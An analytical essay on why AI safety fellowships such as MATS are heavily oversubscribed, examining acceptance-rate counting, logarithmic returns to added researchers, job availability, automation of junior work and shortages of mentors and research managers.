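# What oversubscribed AI safety fellowships reveal about the marginal value of new entrants

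## What the fellowships are and how their acceptance rates are counted

An AI safety fellowship is a program, lasting from a few weeks to several months, in which newcomers do research or policy work under a mentor who already works in the field. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including catastrophe. It includes technical research on the systems and AI governance, which concerns the laws and institutions around them. Fellowships have become a common route into both areas, and far more people want places than get them. MATS, a large fellowship based in Berkeley and London, made offers to fewer than 6% of applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, and several smaller programs appear to be even more selective.

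Some people take such figures as a sign that the field has enough newcomers. Others attribute them to a shortage of mentors, or doubt that the right people are applying. To judge these explanations, it helps to know what the programs offer and what the percentages measure.

### What a fellow gets

The program's main offering is mentorship. MATS planned to bring together 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its summer 2026 cohort, according to *Summer 2026*, its page for applicants. Mentors work alone or in small teams with a shared research agenda, and each of these "streams" reviews and ranks its own applicants. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps when a project stalls.

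For the winter 2027 round, MATS offers twelve weeks with a stipend of $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. Fellows on technical tracks can also spend up to $16,000 a month on compute, the rented processing power needed for experiments on AI models. About three quarters of fellows then continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months. MATS estimates that roughly 60% of fellows' total time in the program falls in that extension, so an offer often leads to much more than the initial twelve weeks.

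Two other programs resemble MATS in level and pay. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a four-month fellowship in which fellows choose among project ideas that its researchers pitch and get about $15,000 a month for compute. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, sharing a workspace in Berkeley or London, according to the University of Chicago's listing *Anthropic Fellows Program*. The research center Constellation hosts Astra, a five-month fellowship in Berkeley that pays $8,400 a month and provides a research budget of about $15,000 a month, according to the listing *Astra Fellowship*.

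In Britain, Pivotal hosts about 25 fellows in a London office for nine weeks, each with an outside mentor. LASR Labs, also in London, has teams of three or four each write one technical paper in thirteen weeks under a supervisor. ERA runs an eight-week program in Cambridge on technical and governance questions. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, has fellowships in London and Washington. According to its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, the Washington fellows pursue a research project of their own choice under expert guidance.

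SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) differs from the other fellowships. Kairos, an organization that works on growing the AI safety field, runs it as a remote, part-time, unpaid program. That makes it cheap to enlarge, and its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects.

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), a forum post, sorts dozens of these programs by how ready an applicant should be. It puts MATS, Anthropic's fellowship and Astra at the top level, and SPAR, LASR, ERA, Pivotal and GovAI one level lower, among programs for people doing a first real project. The author concedes that the placements are based partly on impression, and one reader objected to grouping SPAR with ERA.

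### From fellowship to job

Programs advertise high placement rates. Of the MATS alumni who finished before 2025, 80% work in AI safety or security, and 10% of alumni have co-founded startups in the area. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* reports that more than 80% of the first Astra cohort are in full-time AI safety roles. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows later joined Anthropic, which makes that fellowship look much like an extended hiring process.

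In a MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, 32 of the 123 respondents said the program had given them better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger resume, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. So a large part of what alumni valued was certification and contacts, which help the person who gets the place but may only change who gets hired. The survey was voluntary and drew mostly engaged and successful alumni, so its results probably make the program look better than it is. Placement figures also don't show where the same people would have gone without a fellowship. Someone strong enough to win a place at MATS might well have found another way in.

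### How 2,203 applicants became 126 offers

An acceptance rate is offers divided by applications. A full count exists only for MATS's summer 2026 round, in MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. It is one of 31 analyses of the program's anonymized application records, generated on 10 May 2026 to help plan the autumn selection. The analyses are unsigned, and the overview page, MATS (2026), reads more like a working paper than an official report, but the figures for each stage are precise and add up.

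In all, 2,203 people applied, counting each person once. They first filled in a general form about their background and motivation and picked the broad research areas, or tracks, that interested them. A language model then screened out 212 people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, leaving 1,991.

The second screen was much harsher. Language models scored the remaining applications against written criteria. On the largest track, empirical research, half of the score came from research skills, 35% from technical execution and 15% from soft skills. This screen cut 1,187 people, about 60% of those remaining, and left 804 for mentors to choose from. Nearly two thirds of all applicants were out before the streams began their review.

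The 804 then applied to particular streams, and 519 of them received some interest, such as an invitation to an interview or a work test (a sample task that imitates the job). In the end, 189 were ranked by at least one stream, meaning it was willing to take them. Of these, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

A different kind of barrier stopped the 63. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* treats a ranking as the clearest sign that the selection process picked someone, because cohort size limits offers but not rankings. Applicants whom a stream had ranked had a two-in-three chance of an offer, compared with about one in six for applicants who had only reached the streams.

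The overall rate was 5.7%, but rates also varied by track. Among people who chose the empirical track, 6.4% got an offer, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy and 2.2% for compute infrastructure. Applicants could choose several tracks, so an offer to someone who chose two is counted under both.

### Two rates for one cohort

MATS accepted 4.3% of the people who completed the first stage of its summer 2025 application, and about 7% of those who completed every stage.

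MATS's *Summer 2025* reports a cohort of 98 fellows, and MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 1,454 finished applications for that cohort, which gives an acceptance rate of 6.7%. If those 98 fellows were 4.3% of the people who started an application, then about 2,300 people started one and over 800 of them never finished.

This is unsurprising given the hours involved. In *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, a fellow who joined in autumn 2026 describes spending about 2 hours on the first form and then 20 to 25 hours on essays for nine streams, with roughly a week to do it all. Eight streams turned the author down and the ninth, at OpenAI, made an offer. Someone who fills in the short form but gives up at the essays counts as an applicant under only one of the definitions. Such people are counted as rejected in the lower rate, whether they lost interest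 or had a job and no free week.

The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. The 5.7% rate for summer 2026 suggests that admission became more selective if compared with 7%, but less selective if compared with 4.3%. The comparison with 4.3% is probably fairer, because both rates divide by everyone who completed the first form. The 2,203 people in the 2026 count include the 1,399 whom the two screens removed before the stream stage. The match is still imperfect, because MATS had shortened the form and, in 2026, reviewed applications centrally for the first time. For the same reason, the rise in completed applications from 1,296 in the preceding cohort to 2,210 (before duplicates were removed) may not be entirely due to growing interest.

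MATS's acceptance rate has fallen sharply since summer 2022, when it accepted 33% of applicants in its first round with open applications. Three years later it accepted 4.3% or 7%, depending on the count. For the winter 2026 round, the applicant yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, had heard that the rate was 8%. The steep fall therefore happened before or during 2025. Since then the rate has stayed in a narrow range, and it varies as much with the counting method as from year to year.

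### The other programs

The figures for fellowships other than MATS are much less well documented. Several are round numbers from organizers, and one is an applicant's recollection. The SPAR breakdown comes from SPAR's *Advice for applying*.

| Program | Round | Acceptance rate | Denominator | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Summer 2026 | 5.7% (126 offers) | 2,203 people who submitted the first form | Full count, MATS |
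| Pivotal | 2026 | About 3 to 3.5% | Applications, not further defined | Organizers' round figure, Pivotal |
| FIG (Future Impact Group) | Some time after 2023 | Under 2% | Not stated | Round figure without a count |
| ERA | Winter 2026 | About 1% | Not stated | Recollection of a successful applicant, yeedrag |
| SPAR | Fall 2025 | About 18% overall | People, accepted to any project | Applicant's figure, yeedrag |
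| SPAR | Fall 2025 | 13%, 20% or 33% | People who applied to 1–2, 3–5 or 6–10 projects | Organizers' breakdown, SPAR |

Anthropic's call for applications to its January 2027 cohort gives the number of past fellows and what became of them, but no acceptance rate. The closest guide for Astra, GovAI and LASR is Pivotal's general remark that programs like its own accept between 1% and 5% of applicants.

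The acceptance rates in the table are not a ranking of difficulty. ERA's 1% is far below MATS's 5.7%, though the forum post mentioned above places ERA one level lower. A program with 30 places and a short form can easily accept a smaller percentage of applicants than one with 120 places and a week of essays. Yeedrag's ERA application took three and a half hours, including interviews, compared with 22 for MATS.

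SPAR's acceptance rate also depends on whether it is counted per person or per application, even within a single round. People who applied to between six and ten projects had a 33% chance of getting into at least one. If each of their applications had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 4% to 6%. The projects also varied widely in popularity, with the most popular receiving 249 applications and the least popular five.

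Acceptance rates for separate programs cannot be combined into a rate for the field, because many people apply to several. One applicant, Yeedrag, applied to seven in one season and received offers from three.

### What one more person would add

The question behind these percentages is about marginal value, which is what one more unit of something adds, given what is already there. Marginal value can differ greatly from average value. Suppose a fellowship has ten places and, for simplicity, that we can put a number on the value of each fellow's work.

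- Ten fellows together produce work worth 100, so the average fellow is worth 10, but the weakest of the ten is worth only 7.
- An eleventh place, which goes to the best of the rejected applicants, worth 6, raises the total to 106, so the marginal value of a place is 6.
- An extra applicant worth 8, with the places still fixed at ten, pushes out the fellow worth 7 and raises the total to 101, so the marginal value of that applicant is 1.

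The last line assumes that the displaced fellow does nothing useful elsewhere. If that person finds another way into the field, the gain is larger.

Suppose the program starts with 100 applicants and a 10% acceptance rate, and then 900 more people apply. If none of the 900 is worth more than 7, the total stays at 100 and they only add work for the reviewers. If one of them is worth 30 and takes the place of someone worth 7, the total rises to 123. The acceptance rate falls to 1% in both cases. So MATS's rate of making no offer to 94 of every 100 applicants doesn't, by itself, show how much the next applicant would add.

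## The case that the field already has enough junior entrants

The long queues may mean that AI safety already has more beginners than it can use, and that one more makes almost no difference. A commenter put this bluntly in 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. Under a post by Matt Reardon, a former adviser at the careers organization 80,000 Hours, the commenter called AI safety "hypercompetitive" and rated the marginal value of another person in the queue as very low. This was one of the commenter's reasons for arguing that students should also consider other catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

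Few people claim that AI safety already has enough junior entrants. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, argues in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that some questions about advanced AI are badly neglected, such as the welfare of AI systems or the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power. He thinks people who work on these questions will generally do more good than additional researchers in technical safety or safety governance. MATS and similar fellowships already bring people into AI safety, while many of the neglected areas have almost no such route in. Pay also draws people to technical safety, where a starting researcher at some companies can earn around $1 million a year including equity.

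MacAskill adds the large caveat that the neglected areas have few organizations that could employ anyone, so he expects most people to work elsewhere for now and switch later. He also thinks labor is still more of a bottleneck than money for the effective altruism movement as a whole.

Some people who run talent programs come closer to the commenter's view. They wrote in spring 2026 that additional researchers now bring smaller returns, especially those outside the top 10% in research ability, and that research openings often attract dozens of qualified applicants. But they were arguing for training more managers, organizers and founders, so they wanted entrants with other skills rather than fewer entrants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, finds the supply of young technical researchers strong and expects the need for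 them to shrink. It would still welcome new programs that recruit more experienced people or fill particular gaps. No one prominent seems to argue that the field has enough juniors of every kind and should stop looking for more.

MATS had about 17 applicants for each offer in summer 2026, and its mentors picked the ones they thought strongest. The argument is that someone who applies now will therefore usually either miss out or displace a person who is nearly as good. Adding places helps less and less, because each new place goes to a weaker candidate than the last. Each new researcher also arrives after others have taken up the most promising problems. Effective altruists have tried to quantify this last effect.

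### Logarithmic returns

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, proposed that the value a field produces tends to grow with the logarithm of the resources put into it. This gives V = k ln N, where N is the amount of resources, taken here as the number of researchers, and k is a constant that depends on the field. The marginal value is the slope of this curve, k/N, so doubling the number of researchers halves the value of adding one more.

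Cotton-Barratt derives this by treating a field as a collection of separate problems, some much harder than others. Suppose ten problems take one year of work each, ten take ten years and ten take a hundred years. Researchers who start with the easiest will spend 10 years of work on the first group, 100 on the second and 1,000 on the third. If hard problems are on average as valuable as easy ones, each group yields the same benefit for ten times the work of the group before it, so total benefit grows roughly logarithmically with total work.

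The derivation assumes that the difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that the size of a benefit has little to do with its difficulty, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the others. Researchers don't have to know which problems are easiest, because Cotton-Barratt gets roughly the same curve whether they always choose the problem with the best ratio of benefit to difficulty or know nothing and work on everything at once.

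For example, if a researcher who joins a field of 500 people adds one unit of value, then k is 500.

| Researchers in the field | Value of the next researcher | Total value added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 347 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 347 |
| 4,000 | 0.125 | 347 |

Growth from 500 to 2,000 researchers cuts the value of the next one to a quarter. The first 500 newcomers add 347 units, and the next 1,000 add the same amount. AI safety has grown at a comparable speed, from roughly 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Under the formula, this growth would have cut the value of the next worker to about 36% of its 2022 level.

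It is unclear how well the formula applies to AI safety. Cotton-Barratt cites data on drug approvals, the fall in production costs as an industry gains experience, quality of life and the history of research, none of which closely resembles a small research field taking in beginners. In one of his spreadsheet tests, researchers worked in parallel on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. When resources doubled from 1,000 units to 2,000, the marginal value fell by a factor of 1.4 instead of the 2 the formula predicts. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. Cotton-Barratt also warns that the approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field, and AI safety is arguably still near its beginning.

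On other curves, marginal value falls more slowly. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it used a different curve for GiveWell, which recommends charities. On that curve, marginal value is proportional to 1/N^0.375. If AI safety followed it, an additional researcher would be worth 59% as much in a field of 2,000 as in a field of 500, compared with 25% under the logarithmic model. Neither number comes from data on AI safety, so the formula gives much stronger support to the general idea that returns diminish than to any particular rate.

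### Fellows and jobs

A newcomer also needs a job, or at least funding, to add even this reduced value for long. According to *Talent Constraints*, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should finish programs in 2026. A single MATS cohort of 120 would be 5% or 6% of that, so most of them must come from elsewhere.

The whole field may be smaller than this one year's output of fellows. A count covering 115 organizations found that in September 2025 about 600 people worked full-time at technical AI safety organizations, and about 500 at organizations for governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The technical side had been growing by about 21% a year, which would mean some 130 more full-time positions in the following year. If the non-technical side grew as fast, the total would be about 230, or roughly one new position for every nine fellows. Departures would open further vacancies, but many of the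 openings would not be for juniors.

The headcount is shaky, however. Its compiler found organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. The count gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 full-time staff, but a researcher there put the true number of technical staff at about 18 and pointed out that the count missed many academics and Chinese institutes. There were errors in the other direction too. A member of a Cambridge center listed with 25 people thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on relevant questions. The talent-program organizers who wrote in spring 2026 spoke of "a few thousand researchers", several times the 2025 figure. *Talent Constraints* treats a 2023 estimate as the last good one and calls for a new one for 2026.

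The number of fellows is uncertain in other ways. *Talent Constraints* doesn't break it down by program, and not everyone who finishes a fellowship is looking for a job, since some are students who will go back to their degrees. Others may appear in the total twice, because many people do a part-time program such as SPAR before a full-time one such as MATS. If 80% of 2,000 fellows went on to work in AI safety, the share MATS reports for its older alumni, they would fill 1,600 jobs, more than the entire field had in the 2025 count. Either the field is much larger than that count, or many fellows are counted more than once, or most programs place far fewer people than MATS does.

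Fellows would still outnumber new positions under generous assumptions. If the field had 3,000 people and grew by 30% a year, it would add 900 positions in a year, fewer than half the number of fellows. The ratio of fellows to new positions would be about two to one instead of nine to one, which matters a lot to someone deciding whether to apply.

Nobody seems to have published a count of junior vacancies to replace this rough arithmetic, and *Talent Constraints* has none. Anthropic's fellowship has a hiring rate of over 35%, which comes to perhaps 70 people since early 2025 if the rate applies to everyone who has taken part. That rate is high for a hiring program, but hiring on this scale could absorb only a small part of one year's fellows across the field.

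Juniors who can't find work now might become useful with experience, but a commenter on *Stop applying and get to work*, a post from November 2025, argues that there aren't many senior jobs for them either, because "there isn't enough money". If that is right, better training would only leave them competing for senior jobs instead of junior ones. Many employers disagree, and say they can't find experienced researchers.

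### What automation does to junior work

Employers may also need fewer juniors in future. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills they needed. Their organizations expected demand for junior technical execution (writing the code and running the experiments that someone else has designed) to fall within two to five years. They expected to need more people with research taste (the ability to pick promising questions and judge what to do next) and more people who could direct AI systems.

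The interviewees' reason was that AI tools help experienced people more. Teams at some frontier companies said their work had changed completely in three years, and that they were moving toward AI agents that build whole features on their own. A senior engineer notices and corrects an agent's badly designed code, while a junior engineer often accepts it and somebody has to rewrite it later. So the tools can do much of what a beginner used to do, but checking their output still requires skills that beginners mostly lack.

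This also fits the logarithmic model. MacAskill points out that once AI can fill a role, an organization can buy as much of that labor as it can afford without a hiring round. If AI systems did the work of 6,000 researchers in a field of 2,000 people, N in the formula would be 8,000 and the value of one more person would again fall to a quarter of what it was. But that calculation treats people and AI systems as interchangeable. The interviews suggest that AI is closer to a complement for the most experienced people, since a good researcher with many agents to direct may be worth more than before.

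The forecast is tentative. Teichman describes the report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and MATS chose which organizations to interview. Those organizations said their strongest demand at the time was for "Iterators", MATS's term for researchers who quickly run experiments on an established agenda. That is close to the work they expected to automate. A reader who asked how well the predictions in MATS's 2024 report had held up was told that MATS hadn't formally assessed them, but that the picture seemed directionally right and subject to change. However, AI agents have improved a great deal since the interviews, so the near end of the two-to-five-year range looks more likely than the far end.

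The forecast is also about a type of work, and the people who do that work now will not stay juniors. Someone who enters in late 2026 and finds a first job will have one to four years of experience by the time demand is predicted to have fallen. The forecast is therefore a better argument against training many people purely to execute experiments than against taking in beginners at all.

Automation is also a problem outside AI safety. In the discussion under Reardon's post, another participant doubted that "don't go into AI safety, do X instead" would be reliable advice for most X, since the whole job market may look very different in a few years. Someone who gives up on entering AI safety and chooses another field where beginners write code or draft memos may find those tasks being automated there too.

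### What a queue can't measure

The number of people who apply to a fellowship depends partly on what it offers. If MATS doubled its stipend, more people would presumably apply, but the number of safety problems that need work would stay the same. The number of applicants is useful to someone estimating their chances of getting in, but it doesn't show how much useful work is left undone.

The number of jobs isn't a direct measure of need either, since it depends on how much money funders and companies provide. That amount could grow soon. MacAskill expects billions of dollars in new donations as shares in AI companies rise in value and their holders give some of the money away. If much of this went to AI safety salaries, the ratio of fellows to jobs could improve quickly, even with the same fellows and the same problems. But it takes longer to find supervisors than to fund salaries, so the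 improvement might be slower than the amount of money suggests.

The logarithmic model has a similar gap. Cotton-Barratt's N is the amount of work done on the field's problems. A fellow who finishes a program and then spends a year sending out applications adds almost nothing to N, and the same is true of a beginner whom nobody has time to guide. The model can be used to estimate the value of a well-placed researcher's work, but it assumes that the field can put newcomers to use, which people doubt because of the queue.

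The marginal value k/N also shrinks as the field grows but never reaches zero, so the formula can't identify a point at which the field has "enough" entrants. It can only support a comparison with other careers. If a researcher in a field of 500 did ten times as much good as the same person would in their next-best career, the ratio would still be 2.5 after the field grew to 2,000. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* makes the general point that diminishing returns don't guarantee that a less crowded area is a better place for the next dollar or person, since areas also differ in other ways.

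The value of k may also change. Cotton-Barratt observes that as people do more work in a field, the number of questions they address tends to grow. In AI safety, the systems under study also keep changing, and each generation brings new problems. If k doubled while the field doubled, the next researcher would be worth as much as before. No one has measured whether k has kept pace with the field, but the model predicts a steep fall only if it hasn't.

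A small field can still be unable to take in more people this year. Some people find talk of saturation odd in a field as small as AI safety, and one compared its size with the estimated 690,900 full-time green jobs in the UK in 2023. That comparison is weak evidence against saturation because most green jobs aren't research.

A more serious problem is the assumption that no discovery is worth far more than the rest. Ryan Kidd of MATS argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that if the field is short of ideas, it should back many long shots, and that reaching more smart people outside the field, where most of them are, is critical to starting new research agendas. He isn't worried about lowering the field's quality, because grantmakers and later-stage programs can keep their standards high. In the example above, an ordinary researcher who joins a field of 2,000 adds 0.25 units, but a one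 in a thousand chance of also starting an agenda worth 500 units would add another 0.5 on average.

Employers don't usually pay $1 million for something they have plenty of, so packages of that size suggest that companies see a shortage at the very top, even as large numbers of fellows compete for ordinary junior jobs. MacAskill cites these packages as a reason why AI safety needs less help attracting people, and he is probably right about the people who can get such offers.

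*Talent Constraints* also reports that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. This could support the case for saturation, since it suggests that selectors see little value in the next person on their list. But an applicant who meets the standard of a program with empty places displaces nobody, so one more such applicant adds nearly the full value of a filled place.

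## The case that mentors and senior staff are what is short

The field may have plenty of beginners but too few people who could train and employ them. One more applicant would then add little today, even though there is useful work to do, because too few people have time to show newcomers how to do it. People who hold this view want more supervisors and managers, and they expect new applicants to become more valuable once those roles are filled.

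### What employers told MATS

The main evidence is again Teichman's 23 interviews for MATS. The interviewees came from AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, funders and government bodies. MATS concentrated on technical safety and held fewer governance interviews, so its governance findings are less well supported. Its report doesn't give the number of interviewees who expressed each view. MATS also has an interest in the subject because it supplies these employers with fellows, and the report ends with an appeal for donations.

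Interviewees described many talented juniors whom their organizations couldn't absorb. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality of supervision falls, though MATS Research doesn't say how many. An organization that hires too quickly therefore overwhelms its senior staff, even if it has plenty of money. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, said in a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling every year. At that rate, the team adds two newcomers a year for each person already on it.

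Employers respond with "hyper-selective" hiring. They look for people who need very little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda and contribute right away. A junior researcher who would become productive after six months of guidance is a poor candidate for a team where nobody has time to guide them.

The same lack of time makes references very important. A hiring mistake would use up scarce supervision, so employers rely on people who have worked directly with a candidate and whose judgment they already trust. Interviewees considered such references better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references were of little use to them, because professors praise all their students. A newcomer therefore needs a supervisor to get the reference that leads to a job with little supervision, so a shortage of mentors also limits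 how many newcomers can get references.

MATS's admissions records support part of this account. MATS reports that references from AI safety organizations were the type of reference most strongly associated with selection in summer 2026. In earlier cohorts, however, these references were only modestly related to how mentors later rated the fellows, and other parts of the application explained most of that relationship. Mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, which weakens any such correlation. Still, a good reference may partly show that someone knows the right people.

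Employers also found that three-month fellowships were often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close guidance. Some nevertheless wanted four-week trials used purely for hiring, which would produce less research but let employers see four or five times as many candidates.

Some larger, well-established organizations were an exception. Their teams clearly had the capacity to grow, but internal limits on headcount prevented them from hiring, so more mentors or better applicants would have made no difference. A commenter on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* objected that anyone who simply wants the field to grow could join a big organization such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, since these can take in a lot of talent. Headcount limits weaken this objection because they keep some big organizations from using the capacity they have.

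### Where a hiring bar comes from

Kidd reported that hiring managers say they have the money and a clear need, but that applicants fall below their bar. Whether those applicants could have been useful depends on why the bar is set where it is.

Some safety work may itself require senior staff. Frontier AI companies employ people to build safety measures into their products, and a measure that reduces harmful output must not make the model worse at following instructions or writing code. According to MATS Research, this takes senior engineering skills that people usually develop over years in industry. The companies often fill these roles with their own engineers, who already know the systems. An extra supervisor wouldn't make a beginner ready for this work soon.

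An organization's capacity to supervise may also determine how good a candidate must be to get hired. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that in a fast-growing organization, the main question becomes whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management. He said that managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people each, and believed that one manager in Anthropic's Alignment Science team had 18. Giving each of 18 people two hours a week would take 36 hours. A team like this has to reject a candidate who needs close guidance for the first six months, even one who would do good work afterward, but it could hire that candidate if it had a second manager.

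The number of "qualified" applicants therefore depends on how much help they would get. In 2023, the founder of one AI safety organization guessed that there were about two suitable people per opening if they had to contribute within a month, and about twenty if they had up to half a year and decent mentorship. These were impressions from a hiring round rather than counts, but the tenfold difference comes largely from the founder's assumptions about training.

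Rejected applicants can rarely tell which kind of bar they missed. It would help to ask employers whether they would have made an offer with one more good manager, but MATS Research doesn't report asking this.

### A model in which mentors set the number of places

A simple formula for a fellowship makes the claim more precise:

P = min(A, M × r)

P is the number of fellows placed, A is the number of suitable applicants, M is the number of mentors and r is the number of fellows per mentor. P equals the smaller of the two quantities in the brackets.

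MATS planned for 100 mentors and 120 fellows in summer 2026, so r was 1.2. At least 189 applicants were suitable, in the sense that one or more streams were willing to take them. The formula gives the smaller of 189 and 120, which is 120, close to the 126 offers that MATS made. A 2,204th applicant might raise A but would leave P at 120. An outstanding applicant could still improve the cohort by displacing someone weaker, but the formula measures only the number of places. Each additional mentor would add 1.2 places until there were about 158 mentors, enough for all 189 suitable applicants.

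The formula treats the whole program as one pool, but mentors choose their own fellows, so the minimum applies within each stream. Suppose two streams have three places each. If fifty suitable people want to join the first and only one wants to join the second, the program places four people instead of six. Another applicant who suits the second stream would then fill an empty place, however long the overall queue is. The same seems to happen between programs, since some fellowships leave places empty. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts roughly 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, and at least a few of these have unfilled places.

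A more serious weakness is that r isn't fixed. MATS had 63 fellows under 20 mentors in winter 2023–24, and the ratio has fallen since.

| MATS cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | about 55 | 1.8 |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The figure of 55 mentors is a reader's count from the MATS website. The counts may not be comparable, because MATS treated two people who shared fellows as one mentor in some of its winter 2024–25 statistics. If more mentors now work in teams, part of the fall in r comes only from a change in counting. But given the table, it is hard to believe that 1.2 fellows is the most a mentor can handle. At the winter 2023–24 ratio, the 100 mentors of summer 2026 would have had room for 315 fellows, more than the number of applicants any stream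 had ranked.

The number of fellows a mentor can take depends mainly on the mentor's hours. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*, the page for one stream, describes one to two hours of weekly one-to-one meetings as standard. A mentor with four hours a week could take two fellows at two hours each, or four at one hour each. Replacing half of each one-hour meeting with a single shared hour would make room for six. These figures leave out the time spent reading drafts and answering messages, so the real gain would be smaller.

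Research managers can also take work off mentors. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026), a job advertisement, lists giving feedback on papers, leading research meetings and helping mentors manage people among the duties. A research manager on another fellowship looked after six research groups in winter 2025–26, and said a typical group had one mentor and three or four mentees.

AI tools could also increase r, because a fellow can get quick feedback on an experiment or a summary of earlier work without waiting for the weekly meeting. However, someone experienced still has to check what a beginner's AI agents produce. Research bounties, which are cash prizes for answering a posted research question, have the same problem. One MATS mentor thought that checking the entries would take so long that spending those hours on mentoring would yield more research.

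Each of these methods makes room for more fellows by giving each one less of the mentor's time. That may be worthwhile for the research. But employers value fellowships largely because a senior person has watched the fellow work, and a mentor who sees a fellow only in group meetings can't write as informative a reference.

### The other roles that are hard to fill

Research managers are also scarce. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, from January 2026, calls research management "a substantial bottleneck". The job requires management experience, strong interpersonal skills and some familiarity with AI safety research. People who care about the field usually want to do the research themselves. A good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, and 80,000 Hours suggests that project managers and executive coaches could do the work well.

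Pay may be another reason. MATS advertised $130,000 to $180,000 a year for the job in Berkeley, while Kidd guessed that a junior software engineer at a frontier AI company earns about $350,000. Some people who could manage researchers could earn far more elsewhere, so MATS may be short of managers only at the salary it offers.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which draws partly on its author's interviews with five senior professionals, reports that in operations, organizations struggle most to find a head of operations or chief of staff. A good one may allow an organization to hire several more researchers. Candidates tend to be either juniors who share the organization's mission or experienced people who don't. Many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations, so a job can draw many applicants and still be hard to fill.

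Only 30 to 60 people work as grantmakers in AI safety, and together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If 45 grantmakers gave out $300 million, each would be responsible for nearly $7 million. They leave promising opportunities unfunded because they lack time. Kidd says a shortage of grantmakers, founders and field-builders holds back growth and has made both the training programs and the job market so selective.

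It is less clear that grantmakers must be senior. 80,000 Hours has described grantmaking as a job people grow into after years in a field, but one grantmaker at Coefficient Giving got the job straight after graduate school, as a first full-time role in AI safety. Another grantmaker said foundations often do better hiring a young person and letting them learn, because an experienced person would usually have to give up too much valuable work. Research management and founding an organization draw on much the same people, so using experienced researchers to fill one shortage can worsen another.

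These reports of shortages are less independent than they look. 80,000 Hours wrote its list after talking to Kidd, though it says other leaders in the field agree. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that it relies heavily on Kidd and MATS outside its section on grantmaking, though it mentions that BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, also found a need for senior researchers. Earlier, in April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, described managers as the most important role it was hiring for and expected a lack of them to limit its growth. The shortage of managers is therefore probably real, but nobody has measured its size.

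Experienced people also have trouble getting into the field. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* describes the field as very short of talent, yet reports "countless stories" of mid-career professionals who want to enter it. Employers want experience combined with knowledge of AI safety, and someone who has managed engineers for fifteen years may have only the experience. There may therefore be potential managers outside the field, but few ways for them to gain the background they lack.

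### Would-be mentors also queue

In the comments under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022 but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. If mentors were simply scarce, MATS would accept almost every qualified applicant, so the shortage can't be one of volunteers.

MATS reported that 87 people applied to be mentors for its winter 2024–25 program. Together they wanted about 223 fellows, while MATS planned to accept 80 fellows. Twelve advisors from research organizations, AI companies, think tanks and funders rated the applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in their own areas of expertise. MATS generally accepted those with an average of 7 or more, and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research. It ended up with 38 mentors.

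The evidence on why MATS turned away the other 49 is mixed. MATS chose its cutoffs partly to get highly rated mentors, but also to arrive at 80 fellows, so some of the rejected mentors would presumably have been good enough for a larger program. The balance between research areas mattered too. MATS accepted 7 of 24 applicants in interpretability but 11 of 18 in oversight and control, which deals with supervising AI systems and limiting the harm they can do. In its account of an earlier cohort, MATS explained that the value of one more mentor depends on which others it has already chosen.

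Money was probably a limit at the time. While raising funds for summer 2025, Kidd wrote that MATS would love to take more of the interested mentors and fellows, at $35,000 per fellow, and that earlier donations had paid for about 11 extra fellows. The winter mentors had asked for 143 more fellows than MATS planned to accept, which would have cost about $5 million at that price. Money seems to have been less of a constraint by the end of 2025, when Kidd called MATS well funded, although it was raising more to grow, at $40,800 for each additional fellow.

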